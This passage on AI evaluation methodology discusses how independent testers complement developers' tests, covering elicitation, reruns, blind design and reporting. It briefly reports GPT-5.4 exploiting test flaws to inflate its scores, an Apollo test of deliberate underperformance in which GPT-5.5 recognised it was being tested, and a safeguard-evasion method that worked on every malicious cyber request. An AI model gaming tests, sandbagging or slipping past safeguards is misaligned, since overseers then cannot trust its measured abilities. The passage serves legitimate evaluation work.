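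Filling in the developer's column is harder. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025) compared the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Although these were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, none gave an example question or full details of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities. Newer reports may be better, but an outsider who has only documents like these can't tell whether a planned test would repeat the developer's.

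Changing a test's format can provide new information even when the subject stays the same. In one of the biology tests, models solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's version required one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's creators later used a harder version that required all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The two versions used slightly different sets of questions, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the harder format showed an improvement that OpenAI's format didn't, perhaps because both models had already reached the highest score that OpenAI's format could usefully measure.

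The most important choice may be how to *elicit* an ability, meaning how to get the model to perform at its best. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should attack as strongly as a realistic opponent could.

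The token budget also affects the result. OpenAI cites a test by the UK institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit. If the developer and an outsider both stop at 10 million, they may agree that the model can't do something it could do with more tokens. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a result as a lower bound.

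OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own harness for coding agents. This should prevent them from underestimating a model because they used a poor harness. But if every evaluator used only Codex, they would all miss behaviour that appears only in other harnesses, which is the shared-tools problem from the probability models. Evaluators can run the baseline in Codex and also test with a harness of their own.

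The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards shows how well an independent test can build on the developer's own. OpenAI supplied malicious cybersecurity requests that the model was supposed to refuse. The institute's experts kept those requests but built their own harness, which added the same method of evading the safeguards to each one. The method worked on every request. The finding came from this new method, since OpenAI already considered the requests dangerous.

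Tests should also be private where possible. A model may have seen published questions in training, and its score would then partly measure memory. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks, and the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers won't log its questions. But readers can't judge a test they can't see. Claude Opus 4's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts. They suggest publishing one example, with dangerous details removed if necessary, which would give away little.

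Operational profiles apply to AI models too. To test whether a beginner could use a model to cause harm, the UK institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. An expert's prompts would show what information the model can provide, but not how much of it a beginner could get. The institute also runs studies that compare people using a model with people using existing tools such as internet search. These studies are more realistic but take too long to cover every subject.

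The more often testers repeat each scenario, the fewer scenarios they can try on the same budget. The institute says that its expert testers usually try each scenario only once. If a model does something harmful in 2% of runs, a single run will probably miss it, and a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Experts can't repeat a long conversation 149 times, but they can pass their most worrying scenarios to an automated test that does. OpenAI adds that a low success rate may still matter if attempts are cheap. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, an attacker spends $250 on average for each success.

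Developers' logs can reduce the number of runs an outsider needs. If the developer has already run a prompt 1,000 times without trouble, an outsider will learn almost nothing from ten more runs and is better off trying a new prompt. Outsiders can also look in the logs for things the developer didn't count. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first implied that it could do tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. People then read the records and found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

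Reading a model's reasoning can also change how evaluators interpret a reassuring score. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might prevent its release. The model answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control runs. A second evaluator without access to the reasoning could have repeated the test, got the same scores and found them reassuring.

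OpenAI wrote this guidance for outsiders testing its own products, which is a reason to treat it as a starting point. It covers only tests of a model's abilities and safeguards, not tests for misaligned behaviour, which several of the embedded evaluators are looking for.

The UK institute saves time by testing in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run. If they show something worrying or surprising, the institute spends a week or two on more manual tests, and in the most serious cases it spends several weeks on expert attacks and studies with human participants. This makes sense when a release is close, but the automated tests are probably the ones most similar to the developer's. If both miss a danger, the slower tests, which differ more from the developer's, never take place. The institute considers it an open question how often the automated tests give false reassurance. It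 could find out by occasionally running the slower tests on randomly chosen topics where the automated ones found nothing.

### Working blind or seeing the developer's tests first

An independent tester who reads the developer's tests can avoid repeating them, but may also start to think about the system the way the developer does. For example, someone who has read fifty tests of braking behind other vehicles will easily think of another, but may not think to test whether the system brakes for a horse.

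An outsider who has time for 100 tests and hasn't read the developer's suite might repeat 20 of the developer's tests. If each of the other 80 has a 5% chance of finding something new, the outsider will average four finds. An outsider who has read the suite repeats nothing, but if reading it lowers each test's chance to 4%, the average is still four. Reading the suite therefore helps only if it lowers the chance by less than a fifth. If the outsider would otherwise repeat 60 tests, reading helps as long as it lowers the chance by less than three fifths.

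Whether independent testers should see the developer's tests depends partly on how much they would repeat if they worked blind. At Scania, at most 18% of the complete-vehicle tests repeated earlier work, and in the phone study only a small share of the repeats occurred between levels of testing. Avoiding repeats would have saved fairly little in either case. Seeing the developer's tests may be more useful for revealing gaps, which could help a tester find more faults per test than a blind tester would.

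The outsider can get most of both benefits by designing tests blind, then reading the developer's suite before running any tests. Working blind keeps the suite from shaping the outsider's ideas, and reading it afterward lets the outsider drop repeated tests and fill gaps. Some of the designed tests will never run, but designing a truck test takes far less effort than running one. With AI models the reverse is often true, because running another automated test may take less effort than checking whether it is a repeat.

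The UK institute already does something similar, though its aim is to save time before a release. It designs and reviews its tests, and drafts the form of its report, before it gets access to the model, leaving only details such as the final prompts until later. This fixes the main ideas before the model's behaviour can influence them. An evaluator could likewise fix its main ideas before seeing the developer's results. During testing, the institute wants to see those results to calibrate its own. But it doesn't want to reveal its full methods, because the developer could then prepare the next model for the same tests.

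Capture–recapture also requires blind testing. If a tester deliberately avoids defects the developer has found, their findings will overlap little or not at all, and the formula will greatly overestimate how many defects remain. A large team could keep a few members blind throughout and base the estimate only on the defects those members find.

### How much effort to spend on repeats

An outsider can check a developer's claims by rerunning only some of the tests, because a random sample can represent the whole suite. Suppose a developer reports that 200 tests passed, but ten of them would fail if rerun. An outsider who reruns 30 tests chosen at random has an 81% chance of hitting at least one of the ten. Rerunning 60 raises the chance to 97%, and further reruns add very little.

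The number of reruns needed hardly depends on the size of the suite. If the developer reports 2,000 tests and 100 are wrong, 30 reruns still have a 79% chance of catching at least one. A fixed number of reruns therefore makes more sense than a fixed percentage of the suite. For an outsider with time for 300 tests, 30 reruns would take a tenth of the effort and leave the rest for new tests. The developer shouldn't know in advance which tests the outsider will rerun.

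A random sample could miss the one result a release depends on, so the outsider should also rerun any test whose failure would change the decision. If the only purpose is to check one claim, such as that a model falls below a danger threshold, the outsider may reasonably devote most of the effort to repeating and varying the test for that claim.

Repeating a developer's test on an AI model takes many runs. If a developer reports that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and an outsider sees it misbehave twice in 100, the developer's figure may still be right, since two or more cases would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Five cases would be good evidence against the figure, because if it were right, five or more would occur less than 1% of the time.

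However the testing is divided, the outsider should report the division. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, provides a model. Its handbook, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), sets out what evaluators have to do, and *Scheme Note 15 Testing*, from the Swedish defence procurement agency FMV, gives guidance on how to report it. The note calls for separate descriptions of the developer's tests, the evaluator's independent tests and the evaluator's attempts to break in. Each description should state who ran the tests, where and when, and on which versions of the product. For the independent tests, the note also covers how many of the developer's tests the evaluator repeated. If evaluators of AI models published the same number, readers could see how much of the agreement between an outsider and a developer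 came from running the same tests.
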